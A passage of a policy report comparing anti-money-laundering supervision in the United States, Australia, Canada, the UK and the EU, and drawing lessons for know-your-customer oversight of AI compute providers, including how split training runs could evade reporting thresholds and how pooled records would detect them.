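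FinCEN's comments could make the letter tougher or milder. Its staff could check whether brokers or money transmitters had reported the unit's customers as suspicious. If several had, FinCEN might urge the OCC to demand a longer review of past transfers. If the bank had a strong record of helping investigators, FinCEN might recommend a narrower review.

### Consistency and the risk of weaker supervision

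Consultation should make the regulators more consistent. FinCEN would see planned actions from several agencies and could point out, for example, that the FDIC was about to demand much more than the OCC had demanded for the same fault. The regulators could do some of this themselves by comparing cases, but they lack FinCEN's knowledge of how investigators use the reports.

Treasury also wants examiners to pay less attention to paperwork. In an October 2025 speech that FinCEN quotes in support of the proposal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FDIC Chairman Travis Hill similarly argued in November 2026, when welcoming FinCEN's separate proposal on customer due diligence, that the requirements would work better if banks had more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats, according to the FDIC.

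Comments on FinCEN's earlier plans partly support this view. In 2020, FinCEN asked for ideas on making AML programs more effective and received 111 comments. Some commenters complained that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard for firms to decide where to spend their money. A fuller proposal in 2024 drew 86 comments from members of Congress, financial trade associations, regulatory associations, groups that campaign for corporate transparency, and others. Commenters worried that examiners might penalize firms for moving resources away from low-risk customers, a shift the AML Act encourages. None supported the 2024 wording on this point, and FinCEN replaced it. These comments don't show support for the consultation duty, however, because FinCEN didn't add it until 2026.

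Unnecessary demands from regulators also take up banks' time and money. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA cite an estimate from the Citizens Rulemaking Alliance's comment on a different rule. It estimated that a community bank spends 120 hours of staff time and 20 hours of board time answering one formal demand for correction, plus $15,000 on outside advice in complex cases. Sparing a bank that work when the fault is trivial would be a benefit even if its anti-money-laundering controls did not improve.

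However, supervision can become more consistent without becoming more lenient. FinCEN could use consultation to press a lenient regulator to be stricter, and the agencies could adopt the duty to consult without raising the threshold for action.

The consultation duty favors leniency because it applies only when a regulator plans to act. FinCEN could object that a planned action was too harsh, but a regulator that decided not to act would not have to notify FinCEN in advance. FinCEN might learn of the bank's failing later under the 2004 agreement, but only if the regulator had cited it as significant.

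Early notice could still have helped in a case like HSBC's, where OCC examiners' findings piled up for years. FinCEN would have received drafts of any letters that called for major corrections, and might have noticed the pattern. But FinCEN would have relied on the OCC's papers, so it would probably have missed anything the examiners missed.

The higher threshold is a greater risk to supervision than the consultation duty. A small failure can be an early sign of a large one, but examiners could not demand program-wide repairs until a failure was significant. Until then, they would have to rely on persuasion, which worked badly at savings associations in the early 2000s. The comparison is imperfect because the proposal would still let regulators act on serious failures and badly designed programs. But regulators would have to prove that a failure was significant, and banks would have a reason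 to dispute it.

FinCEN does not know how much laundering the rule would prevent. It expects firms to spend about the same on compliance overall but to shift money from low-risk to high-risk work. It calculates that cutting Americans' unrecovered losses from fraud and scams by 0.2 percent would be worth more than $100 million a year. This shows that even a small improvement would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that the rule would achieve one. The result depends largely on what banks do with the time and money they save. If they use it to watch high-risk customers more closely, supervision could become both lighter and more effective. If they spend less instead, examiners will have fewer ways to make them fix a weak program early.

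The comment period for the April proposals closed on June 9, 2026. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), an announcement for a sponsored seminar, still offered banks advice on preparing for a final rule. FinCEN does not appear to have issued one by early December. It proposed giving firms 12 months after the final rule to comply, so the changes would probably not take effect before December 2027.

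## How other countries concentrated supervision

Many countries have fewer AML supervisors than the United States. If concentrating supervision fixes the problems in the American system, supervisors in those countries should leave fewer firms unexamined and notice serious failures sooner than American supervisors do.

Governments have tried two main designs. The first is a combined agency, which receives firms' reports, as FinCEN does, and also examines the firms. Australia and Canada each have one. The second is a supervisor of supervisors, which leaves most examinations to other bodies but checks their work and presses them to improve. The United Kingdom created one for its legal and accountancy professions in 2018 and now plans to replace it. The European Union is building a stronger one that will also supervise some firms directly. FinCEN's proposal that bank regulators consult it would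 move the United States slightly toward the second design.

### Australia's combined agency

The Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) is both the country's financial intelligence unit and its national AML regulator, according to *Are you a reporting entity under the AML/CTF Act*, a guide by the law firm Bartier Perry. It supervises banks, casinos, money transmitters, crypto exchanges and other businesses. It can examine a firm, order an outside audit, direct the firm to correct a fault and cancel the registration of a money transmitter or crypto exchange. It must go to the Federal Court to seek a large penalty. Firms must send it a compliance report every year.

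The table shows GAO's comparison of four financial intelligence units in 2019–20, with the number of reports per employee added.

| Unit | Staff | Budget (2020 US dollars) | Suspicious activity reports | Reports per employee | Examines firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN (United States) | 272 | $126 million | 2,400,215 | 8,824 | Rarely |
| AUSTRAC (Australia) | 405 | $82 million | 265,000 | 654 | Yes |
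| FINTRAC (Canada) | 355 | $44.9 million | 386,102 | 1,088 | Yes |
| UK Financial Intelligence Unit | Not published | Not published | 573,085 | – | No |

The table counts the examiners who work for AUSTRAC and FINTRAC but not the 8,000 to 10,000 American examiners, who work for agencies other than FinCEN. This makes AUSTRAC and FINTRAC look generously staffed beside FinCEN.

A combined agency should be better able than a divided system to notice when a firm stops sending reports, because its examiners work beside the database. Events at two of Australia's largest banks tested this expectation.

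In 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that accepted cash deposits and immediately credited them to an account. From November 2012 to September 2015 the bank failed to report 53,506 cash transactions of A$10,000 or more on time, about 95 percent of the reportable transactions made through the machines. Money launderers were among the machines' users. AUSTRAC sued in August 2017, and the bank agreed the following June to pay A$700 million.

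Westpac's failure was larger. Between 2013 and 2018 it failed to report on time more than 19.5 million international transfer instructions, including most of those it received from abroad. It also did too little to check customers whose payments to the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia suggested child sexual exploitation. Westpac itself told AUSTRAC about the missing reports in 2018, and it paid A$1.3 billion in 2020.

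Both gaps lasted for years in the supervisor's own database. Commonwealth Bank's would have been hard to spot, since about 19,000 reports a year were missing and AUSTRAC now receives more than two million reports of large cash transactions annually. Westpac's is harder to excuse, because most of a major bank's incoming transfers were missing. Combining the two jobs allowed the supervisor to compare a bank's reports with its business, but did not ensure that anyone would.

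The combined agency did better once it knew about the failures. It did not need a referral from another supervisor, and it obtained penalties large enough to worry every bank in the country. But even with a single AML supervisor, a bank's laundering failures can concern more than one agency. Australia's banking regulator, which does not examine banks for AML compliance, also made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital because of weaknesses in how the bank managed its risks.

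Australia has much the same problem with smaller firms as the IRS does. AUSTRAC (2025) reported that in some sectors a small number of firms file the vast majority of suspicious matter reports, while many others have never filed one. Some of those firms may have had nothing to report, but the agency made better reporting one of its priorities for the year.

AUSTRAC has since taken on many more small firms. Lawyers, accountants and real estate agents came under the law on July 1, 2026, and O'Donoghue, writing for AML Intelligence, expected this to raise the number of regulated firms from 18,000 to about 100,000. With the staff it had in 2019–20, AUSTRAC would then have one employee for every 247 firms, compared with one for every 44 before. Australia has closed a legal gap that remains open in the United States, where most of these professionals have no general duty to run an AML program,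 but it now has to find the examiners to supervise them.

### Canada's combined agency and the Cullen Commission

Canada's equivalent is the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC). It covers banks, credit unions, MSBs, casinos, accountants and the real estate trade. It does not cover lawyers, and merging supervisors cannot close that gap, because the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2015 that the law as Parliament had written it violated the constitution when applied to them.

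In Canada, FINTRAC shared the examination of banks with the national banking regulator until 2021, when the regulator withdrew from AML work to end the duplication. FINTRAC can impose fines without going to court, but for many years the fines were small. In May 2024 it fined TD Bank C$9.2 million, then a record. Five months later FinCEN alone fined the bank's American business $1.3 billion. The two agencies were punishing different conduct, and Canadian law set far lower maximum fines for each violation, so FINTRAC was not necessarily the weaker examiner. But the difference shows that a sole supervisor may still lack a strong deterrent. In October 2025 FINTRAC imposed a much larger fine, C$177 million, on the operator of Cryptomus, a crypto payments platform.

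The fullest criticism of the Canadian system came from a public inquiry in British Columbia, where suspicious cash had flowed into casinos for years. Its commissioner, the judge Austin Cullen, heard nearly 200 witnesses over 130 days of hearings and concluded in *Final Report* (Cullen, 2022) that the federal AML regime was not effective.

Cullen's best-known evidence concerned FINTRAC's intelligence work. In 2019–20 the agency received more than 31 million reports but made only 2,057 disclosures to law enforcement, 355 of them to authorities in British Columbia, according to OCCRP's *Canada Ill-Equipped In Fight Against Money Laundering*. That is about one disclosure for every 15,000 reports, but this ratio exaggerates the problem because most of the reports were routine reports of large transactions, and a single disclosure can draw on many reports. There was about one disclosure for every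 190 suspicious transaction reports, of which GAO counted 386,102.

The number is still low, which matters so much partly because Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database and depend on the agency to decide what to send them. In the United States, hundreds of agencies can search FinCEN's database. Canada concentrated both supervision and access to the reports, and concentrating access seems to have caused more of the damage Cullen described. He also blamed the federal police, and Global News quoted his finding that their "lack of attention" had let money laundering grow unchecked since at least 2012.

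There is less evidence about FINTRAC's examinations, but the accountants' body CPA Canada says newspaper reporters found dozens of unlicensed MSBs operating from strip malls and condos around one Canadian city. The IRS has had the same trouble finding such firms.

Cullen recommended adding agencies. According to *The Cullen Commission Report*, a bulletin from the law firm Blakes, he proposed a provincial unit for money-laundering intelligence and investigation and an independent AML commissioner to oversee the province's response. He also wanted British Columbia to regulate MSBs itself, although FINTRAC already examined them. This resembles the American argument for redundancy, that a second agency may act when the main one does not. But a provincial inquiry had no power to reorganize a federal agency, so Cullen could hardly have made improving FINTRAC his main solution.

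### The United Kingdom's overseer of professional bodies

British AML supervision is more divided than American supervision in its treatment of professional firms, which have 23 supervisors. Twenty-two are private professional bodies that supervise lawyers and accountants. The other is the tax authority, HMRC, which supervises accountants and company formation agents who belong to none of those bodies. HMRC shares most of the country's AML supervision with two other public bodies, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, and the Gambling Commission.

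A professional body knows its members' work well, but it depends on their fees and often represents their interests, which gives it a reason to be lenient. In 2018 the government created the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS), within the FCA, to make the bodies' supervision more consistent. OPBAS could inspect a professional body, give it directions and criticize it publicly, but did not examine law or accountancy firms. In its first review, published in 2019, OPBAS found that nearly a quarter of the bodies did no supervision.

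That finding supports having an overseer, because nobody had stated the problem so plainly before. Standards then improved, but the Treasury concluded in 2022 that the remaining weaknesses might require structural change. It consulted on four options the following year. The table summarizes the options and the 95 responses, as reported in the UK government's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025).

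| Option | What would change | Who favored it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger OPBAS | The overseer gains powers; the 22 bodies remain | Most legal and accountancy respondents |
| Fewer professional bodies | A handful keep AML supervision | Few respondents |
| One supervisor for professional firms | A public body takes over from the 22 bodies and part of HMRC | Most financial, public-sector and civil society respondents |
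| One supervisor for every firm | A public body takes over all AML supervision | Few respondents |

Respondents' answers largely followed their interests. The professions wanted to keep their own supervisors, while banks, which already answered to a public supervisor, were happy for lawyers to answer to one too. Support for a single supervisor covering the whole economy was weak in every group, mainly because respondents thought it would be too hard to set up.

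In October 2025 the government decided to make the FCA the single supervisor for professional firms. About 60,000 firms will move. The government expects the FCA to focus its staff on the riskiest firms, punish violations more firmly and share information with the police more easily than 23 bodies can. OPBAS will no longer be needed. HMRC will keep its other sectors, including some MSBs (Financial Institutions News, *Treasury confirms FCA to take over AML supervision responsibility*), and the Gambling Commission will keep casinos. The country will go from 25 supervisors to three, divided by industry, somewhat as the United States divides supervision of banks, brokers and the firms left to the IRS.

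The reform will also create a new overlap, because a law firm that now has one regulator for both professional conduct and money laundering will have two. When the House of Lords debated the change, Lord Vaux called the government's assessment of its costs "almost laughably poor" for ignoring this, according to Rose (2026), in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*. Baroness Kramer said that the FCA seemed to expect professional bodies to keep providing guidance and education without payment. The minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, did not expect materially higher costs but knew of no calculation of them. The Law Society of Scotland warned in November 2026 that the change would weaken the fight against economic crime, according to Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*. The society is not neutral, since it would lose the work, but the risk of losing specialist knowledge is real. A supervisor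 who does not understand how a law firm handles clients' money may not recognize an odd transaction.

None of this has taken effect. The Lords sent the necessary bill to the House of Commons in September 2026, and it was still there on November 27, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government expects the FCA to start supervising the first firms before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030. The reform is evidence that one government became dissatisfied with a supervisor of supervisors, but it will take several years to tell whether the replacement works better.

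### Danske Bank's Estonian branch and the EU AML Authority

The European Union decided to strengthen central supervision after a scandal at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Danske bought an Estonian business in 2007 and soon turned it into a branch. Between 2007 and 2015, customers from outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states, moved about €200 billion through the branch. Danske later investigated the payments and judged a large part of them suspicious.

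Estonia's supervisor was responsible for AML compliance at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, while Denmark's supervised the whole bank, including its management and internal controls. A branch has no separate board or capital, so the people who could fix its controls were in Copenhagen, while the supervisor who could inspect its customer files was in Tallinn. An employee warned Danske's managers in 2013, Estonian inspectors found serious failures in 2014, and the bank wound down the business in 2015. When the scale of the scandal became public, each supervisor said the other had held the main responsibility.

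The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank supervisors, investigated whether two of them had broken EU law. In 2019 its staff proposed finding that they had. The decision belonged to a board made up of the national supervisors themselves, and the board rejected the proposal.

The EU AML Authority opened in Frankfurt in July 2025. In 2027 it will choose about 40 high-risk financial companies and groups that operate in at least six EU countries, and from 2028 it will supervise them directly. Its examination teams will include staff from national supervisors, and a small board of full-time members will make the decisions about individual firms. The authority will be able to order corrections and impose fines.

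National supervisors will continue to supervise every other firm, including nearly all small banks, lawyers and casinos. The authority will review the national supervisors' work, set common standards and, if a national supervisor fails to deal with a serious problem at a financial firm, ask the European Commission for permission to take over supervision of that firm. Financial intelligence units will also stay national, so the authority will not combine supervision with financial intelligence as AUSTRAC does. Where professional bodies supervise their own members, EU law now requires a public authority to oversee them, which is roughly the arrangement the United Kingdom is giving up.

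Direct supervision would settle who was in charge of a branch like Danske's only if the authority had selected the whole group. A bank with offices in three countries would remain with national supervisors even if large amounts of suspicious money flowed through it. Most American banks have one main federal supervisor wherever their branches are, so the closest American parallel is a money transmitter with forty state licenses. The Danske case supports giving a firm that crosses borders a clear lead supervisor more than it supports merging the OCC with the FDIC.

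### How the Financial Action Task Force graded American supervision

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, sends assessors from other countries to evaluate its members. The assessors check whether a country's laws meet 40 recommendations and rate its effectiveness on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low.

In 2016 FATF graded American supervision moderate. Bank examination was one of the stronger parts of the system, while investment advisers, lawyers, accountants and real estate agents were largely outside it. Other countries' grades in that round did not correspond to how many supervisors they had. Australia, which had a combined agency, was also graded moderate in 2015, as was the United Kingdom, which had about 25 supervisors, in 2018. Canada was graded substantial in 2016, when FINTRAC and the banking regulator were both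 examining banks. No country had reached the top grade for supervision by 2022, according to *Unfinished Business*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank.

FATF published a new evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026, based on a visit that March (FATF, 2026). It graded nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial, including supervision of the financial sector, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). The other two, the transparency of company ownership and the supervision of non-financial businesses, received low grades. FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two tracks, with three years to complete a list of actions.

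FATF's grade for American supervision of financial firms appears to have risen from moderate to at least substantial, while supervision remained as divided as before. Part of the rise is probably due to a change in method. In 2016 one grade covered the supervision of every kind of business, but FATF now grades financial and non-financial supervision separately, so unregulated lawyers no longer lower the grade for bank supervision. Even so, the new grade is evidence that a country can supervise its financial sector well with several agencies.

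The United States received a low grade for non-financial supervision mainly because lawyers, accountants, company formation agents and real estate agents have no comprehensive AML duties there. Even a single supervisor would have little to check. Other countries also do poorly. RUSI reported in September 2026 that most countries evaluated in the latest round had received a moderate rating, and that only Singapore had reached substantial.

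### Comparing countries with different banks, laws and crime

These grades are the judgments of visiting officials, who see a system for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the country shows them. The grades do not measure how much laundering a supervisor prevents, and nobody has a good measure of that.

The difference in size alone makes some comparisons with the United States doubtful. Canada has 82 federally regulated banks, according to GAO, while the FDIC alone supervised 3,122 institutions at the end of 2021. An agency of a few hundred people can know most of Canada's banking system in some detail. An American agency doing the same work would need thousands of examiners in offices across the country, and those offices could come to apply different standards, much as separate agencies do.

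Legal differences can also look like differences in design. Canadian privacy law limits what FINTRAC may share, and Canada's constitution protects lawyers. Merging American examiners into FinCEN would not bring those constraints to the United States, or the powers that AUSTRAC has under Australian law. The mix of crime also differs between countries. Dollar payments from around the world pass through American banks, so Danske, whose Estonian customers often paid in dollars, ended up pleading guilty in an American court in 2022 and forfeiting about $2 billion.

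Counting scandals is no better as a test, because a failure becomes a scandal only if someone finds it. Westpac's came to light because the bank reported it, and Danske's because an employee spoke up and journalists obtained records. A country with few known cases may have honest banks or inattentive supervisors. Large penalties are just as ambiguous, since they show that a supervisor was willing to act but also that it had missed something for years.

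The British reform could show the effects of changing supervisors more clearly than a comparison between countries, because the banks, courts and criminals will stay roughly the same. The FCA will take over firms in stages between 2028 and 2030, so for a time similar accountants will have different supervisors. Researchers could compare how often firms in each group are examined, penalized and found to have repeated a fault. The comparison will be fair only if the government does not move the riskiest firms first. It will also be hard to separate the effect of having one supervisor from the effect of having a public one with more money and stronger powers.

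## What the precedent implies for oversight of computing power

Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months. Some developers own their chips, but many rent them from compute providers, companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle that sell access to their data centers. A few companies can therefore see who is using enough computing power to train a leading model. Some researchers want the law to require these companies to identify such customers and report the largest, much as the BSA requires of banks.

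### Know-your-customer duties for compute providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) took the idea of know-your-customer checks from finance. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim began with a loophole in American export controls, which restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. American providers had no duty to check who their customers were.

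Egan and Heim proposed that providers have a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for customers whose use of computing power would exceed a set amount. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners. It would ask what the computing power was for, keep records and tell the government about customers who matched a high-risk profile. One warning sign would be a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day had needed.

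The threshold would be set in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has used without looking at its code or data. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas the government cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted providers to protect AI models from theft, keep records, check what developers told the government and, in some cases, stop serving developers who broke the rules. Their main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which providers were to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. American developers were to report their own large training runs, but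 the order assigned nobody to check those reports. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers keep records on large American customers too, so that the government could compare them with the developers' reports.

### Who oversees computing power now

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Biden's order. Providers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order early in his second term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That removed part of the rule's basis. The rest may still be supported by an order Trump signed in 2021, which told Commerce to have cloud companies identify their customers to combat cyberattacks. It is unclear whether Commerce intends to finish the rule, and the proposed version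 would not have covered American customers.

Two Commerce Department offices already do related work. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls and keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive controlled American technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's AI-testing office. Developers share information with it voluntarily, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.

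Other departments gained a role on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) now decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, the Treasury and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show such a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Commerce is only consulted. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It gives compute providers no new duties and does not mention the Energy Department, whose national laboratories run some of the country's largest supercomputers and employ experts on nuclear weapons.

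In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter later that month (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

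California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own binding requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for developers of powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law is a year old, and its effects will depend on choices the state is still making about how to implement it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines those choices.

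Suppose an American startup rents 50,000 chips from a provider to train a model. The startup may deal with CAISI, the NSA and three states about the model. The export-control office would take an interest in the provider if the customer were foreign. But for an American customer, no examiner appears to check the provider's records of who the customer is and how much computing power it has used under any of these arrangements.

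### What the bills in Congress would change

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would put a new regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. Each would set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table, based on the account by Hashim and colleagues, shows how the bills differ.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
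|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards before internal or external use |

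All three are mainly about the companies that develop models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating computing power itself, because it would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and computing power is one of the main inputs. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

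None of the bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act in July was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, still wants a single federal law that replaces state ones, and calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In September, organizations including Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) jointly asked Senate leaders for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

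Commerce might also have to share its emergency powers. A separate July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed that bill and one of the other three, two departments could each stop a dangerous model.

### The argument from precedent

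Someone who wanted to use the history of the BSA as a case for a single agency could argue as follows:

1. Dividing supervision among several agencies caused serious failures in finance.
2. Oversight of computing power would have the same kind of division.
3. The same failures would follow.
4. One agency should therefore lead.

This argument is a reconstruction. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in Commerce, and Heim and colleagues wanted a centralized authority there, but for other reasons. They thought the government needed to build expertise, and that the new office would benefit from being near the export-control bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. Egan and Heim's summary of the BSA describes FinCEN as the enforcer and omits the eight federal agencies that conduct examinations. A reader could conclude that finance already has the central supervisor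 they recommend for computing.

The claim about finance is only partly true. Egan and Heim themselves describe a failure that had little to do with the number of agencies. Few banks complied with the BSA's reporting duties until regulators began enforcing them in 1985. That year the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply without any merger of supervisors. Treasury's long delay in covering investment advisers would also have constrained a single supervisor, and Australia's single supervisor overlooked millions of missing reports from Westpac.

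Divided supervision did cause some failures. IRS examiners found violations but could not fine anyone, and FinCEN, which could, often did not want the cases. Until the 2004 agreement, bank regulators told FinCEN about serious failures late or not at all. These examples support a narrower version of the argument, that it is risky to separate the power to find a failure from the power to punish it, or to let an agency keep its findings to itself.

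Oversight of computing power is also unlikely to be divided in the same way. BSA supervision developed around examiners who were already visiting banks for other reasons. Egan and Heim point out that no agency already has the staff and experience to police access to cloud computing. If Congress passes one of the Commerce bills, oversight will start with a central regulator, which Treasury did not have in 1970.

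The federal government has already begun to divide oversight of AI among agencies, and the three bills would not abolish the NSA's role or the states'. FinCEN's delegation mostly gives each financial firm one federal examiner, chosen by type of firm, whereas in AI several agencies look at the same few firms, each for its own subject: exports, cyberattacks, safety testing or consumer protection.

Gaps in oversight are likely to appear in different places in computing than in finance. In finance, the IRS was left with the firms that no other agency supervised. In computing, an agency could examine every provider, and the government could still miss something that no agency is responsible for monitoring. A very large purchase by an American customer is one example, because the export-control office focuses on foreign customers, the NSA on what a finished model can do, and the states on what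 developers disclose.

Only some of the BSA's failures would carry over to oversight of computing power. A national provider facing several federal agencies and a growing number of states might well complain of repeated examinations, as nationwide money transmitters did. Standards could differ between states, and between a state and Commerce. The risk that findings will not reach the agency that needs them looks greater than in finance.

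One obstacle is secrecy, because the NSA's benchmarks for AI models are classified. Confidentiality slowed FinCEN in giving private examiners access to suspicious activity reports, and classified findings are even harder to pass to a state official or a civilian examiner without a security clearance.

The other is speed. IRS referrals to FinCEN could take more than a year, while a developer can train a large model in three months. Even the 30-day deadline in the 2004 agreement would use up a third of that time.

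The best reply is that oversight of computing should be easier to coordinate than anti-money-laundering supervision. The agencies would have few firms to discuss, and the most important records would be digital billing figures rather than an examiner's judgment of a compliance program. That advantage is real, but it depends on someone combining the figures, and the number of agencies doesn't determine whether anyone will.

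### A training run split among three providers

Suppose the law requires a provider to report any customer who uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A customer who wants to avoid a report buys 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> from each of three providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Each provider sees only 40 percent of the threshold and reports nothing. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set internal warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, but this customer would stay below those levels too.

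Both papers raise this kind of evasion as a concern and compare it to structuring by bank customers. The numbers here are illustrative, except for the threshold, which comes from Biden's order.

Such a split would have been awkward in 2024, because developers needed their chips close together, but it has since become easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI development, cites Google DeepMind research on training across separate clusters. The researchers produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity between chips. A customer can also use the providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next.

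Heim and colleagues suggested a partial answer that needs no sharing of records. A provider can measure how fast a customer is using computing power as well as how much it has used:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The table shows two ways to buy 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from each provider.

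| How the customer splits the work | Chips at each provider | Time at each provider | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> at one provider's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider after another | 38,600 | 30 days | 75 days |
| All three at once | 12,900 | 90 days | 225 days |

A rule could require a report on any customer whose rate of use would reach the threshold within 90 days. This would detect a customer who moves from one provider to the next, because each provider would see an unusually large cluster, but it would miss a customer who uses all three providers at once. Lowering the rate that triggers a report would detect that customer too, but it would also cover many companies that rent a moderate number of chips all year to run ordinary services.

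Pooled records would reveal both. If all three providers sent their customers' totals to one database, anyone with access could add them up.

| | Records stay with each provider | Records go into one database |
|---|---|---|
| **Several supervisors** | Each sees 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Any with access can see 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| **One supervisor** | Its examiners see 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on each visit | It can see 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

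A single supervisor's examiners could visit all three providers and find that each had followed the rules. They would notice the evasion only if someone compared the customer lists, which amounts to pooling the records by hand. Merging the supervisors therefore does not solve the problem, and the records can be pooled without a merger. Heim and colleagues proposed sharing information between providers to catch split training runs, but they did not conclude that pooling and merging are separate choices. The example supports that conclusion, and so does the BSA, under which hundreds of agencies use one database of reports while several agencies examine the firms.

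A merger would still make it easier to pool information. FinCEN and the CFTC took more than four years to sign an information-sharing agreement, which a single agency would not need.

The database would also have to include smaller purchases. If providers reported only customers above 10<sup>26</sup>, none of the three purchases would be in it. If each of *n* providers reports customers who reach a level *r*, a customer can stay just under *r* at every provider and hide a total of almost *n* × *r*. To ensure that nobody reaches a threshold *T* unseen, the reporting level can be no higher than *T* ÷ *n*. For a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> with three providers, which is low enough to catch the customer in the example, and 10<sup>25</sup> with ten. As the number of providers grows, the government therefore has to receive reports on more small customers to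 find a large one.

The records would also need to identify customers reliably. A customer could rent from three providers through three different shell companies and appear in the database as three small customers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to identify the people who ultimately own a customer. Doing this well may be hard in the United States, which the Financial Action Task Force has just given a low grade for the transparency of its company ownership.

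A total above the threshold would not prove that the customer had broken any rule. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments before the final training run, so they may use two to four times as much computing power as the run itself. The customer in the example might have trained a model with 3 to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. It might also have been running finished models for its users.

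Software can help tell these apart. In one study that Heim and colleagues describe, a program identified which of ten types of AI model a set of chips was working on with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and a customer with something to hide would try to disguise the work. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. Even with a database, examiners would still have to question customers and check their answers.

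Governments could pool the records in at least two ways. Providers could report to a central office, as banks do to FinCEN, or they could compare customers among themselves. Competitors who exchange customer information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked Commerce to work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on guidance. The two antitrust agencies had already said that companies could share information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. Egan and Heim also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. The three providers could use it to learn that they had a customer in common, but they would still need some way to add up what that customer had bought.

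### Few providers, and no examiners to borrow

The BSA covers 368,760 firms. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of large providers, and named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples. Assigning ten examiners to each of those five would take 50 people, compared with the 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners who review firms for BSA compliance. The IRS could not visit most of its firms because there were too many, a problem a compute supervisor would not have.

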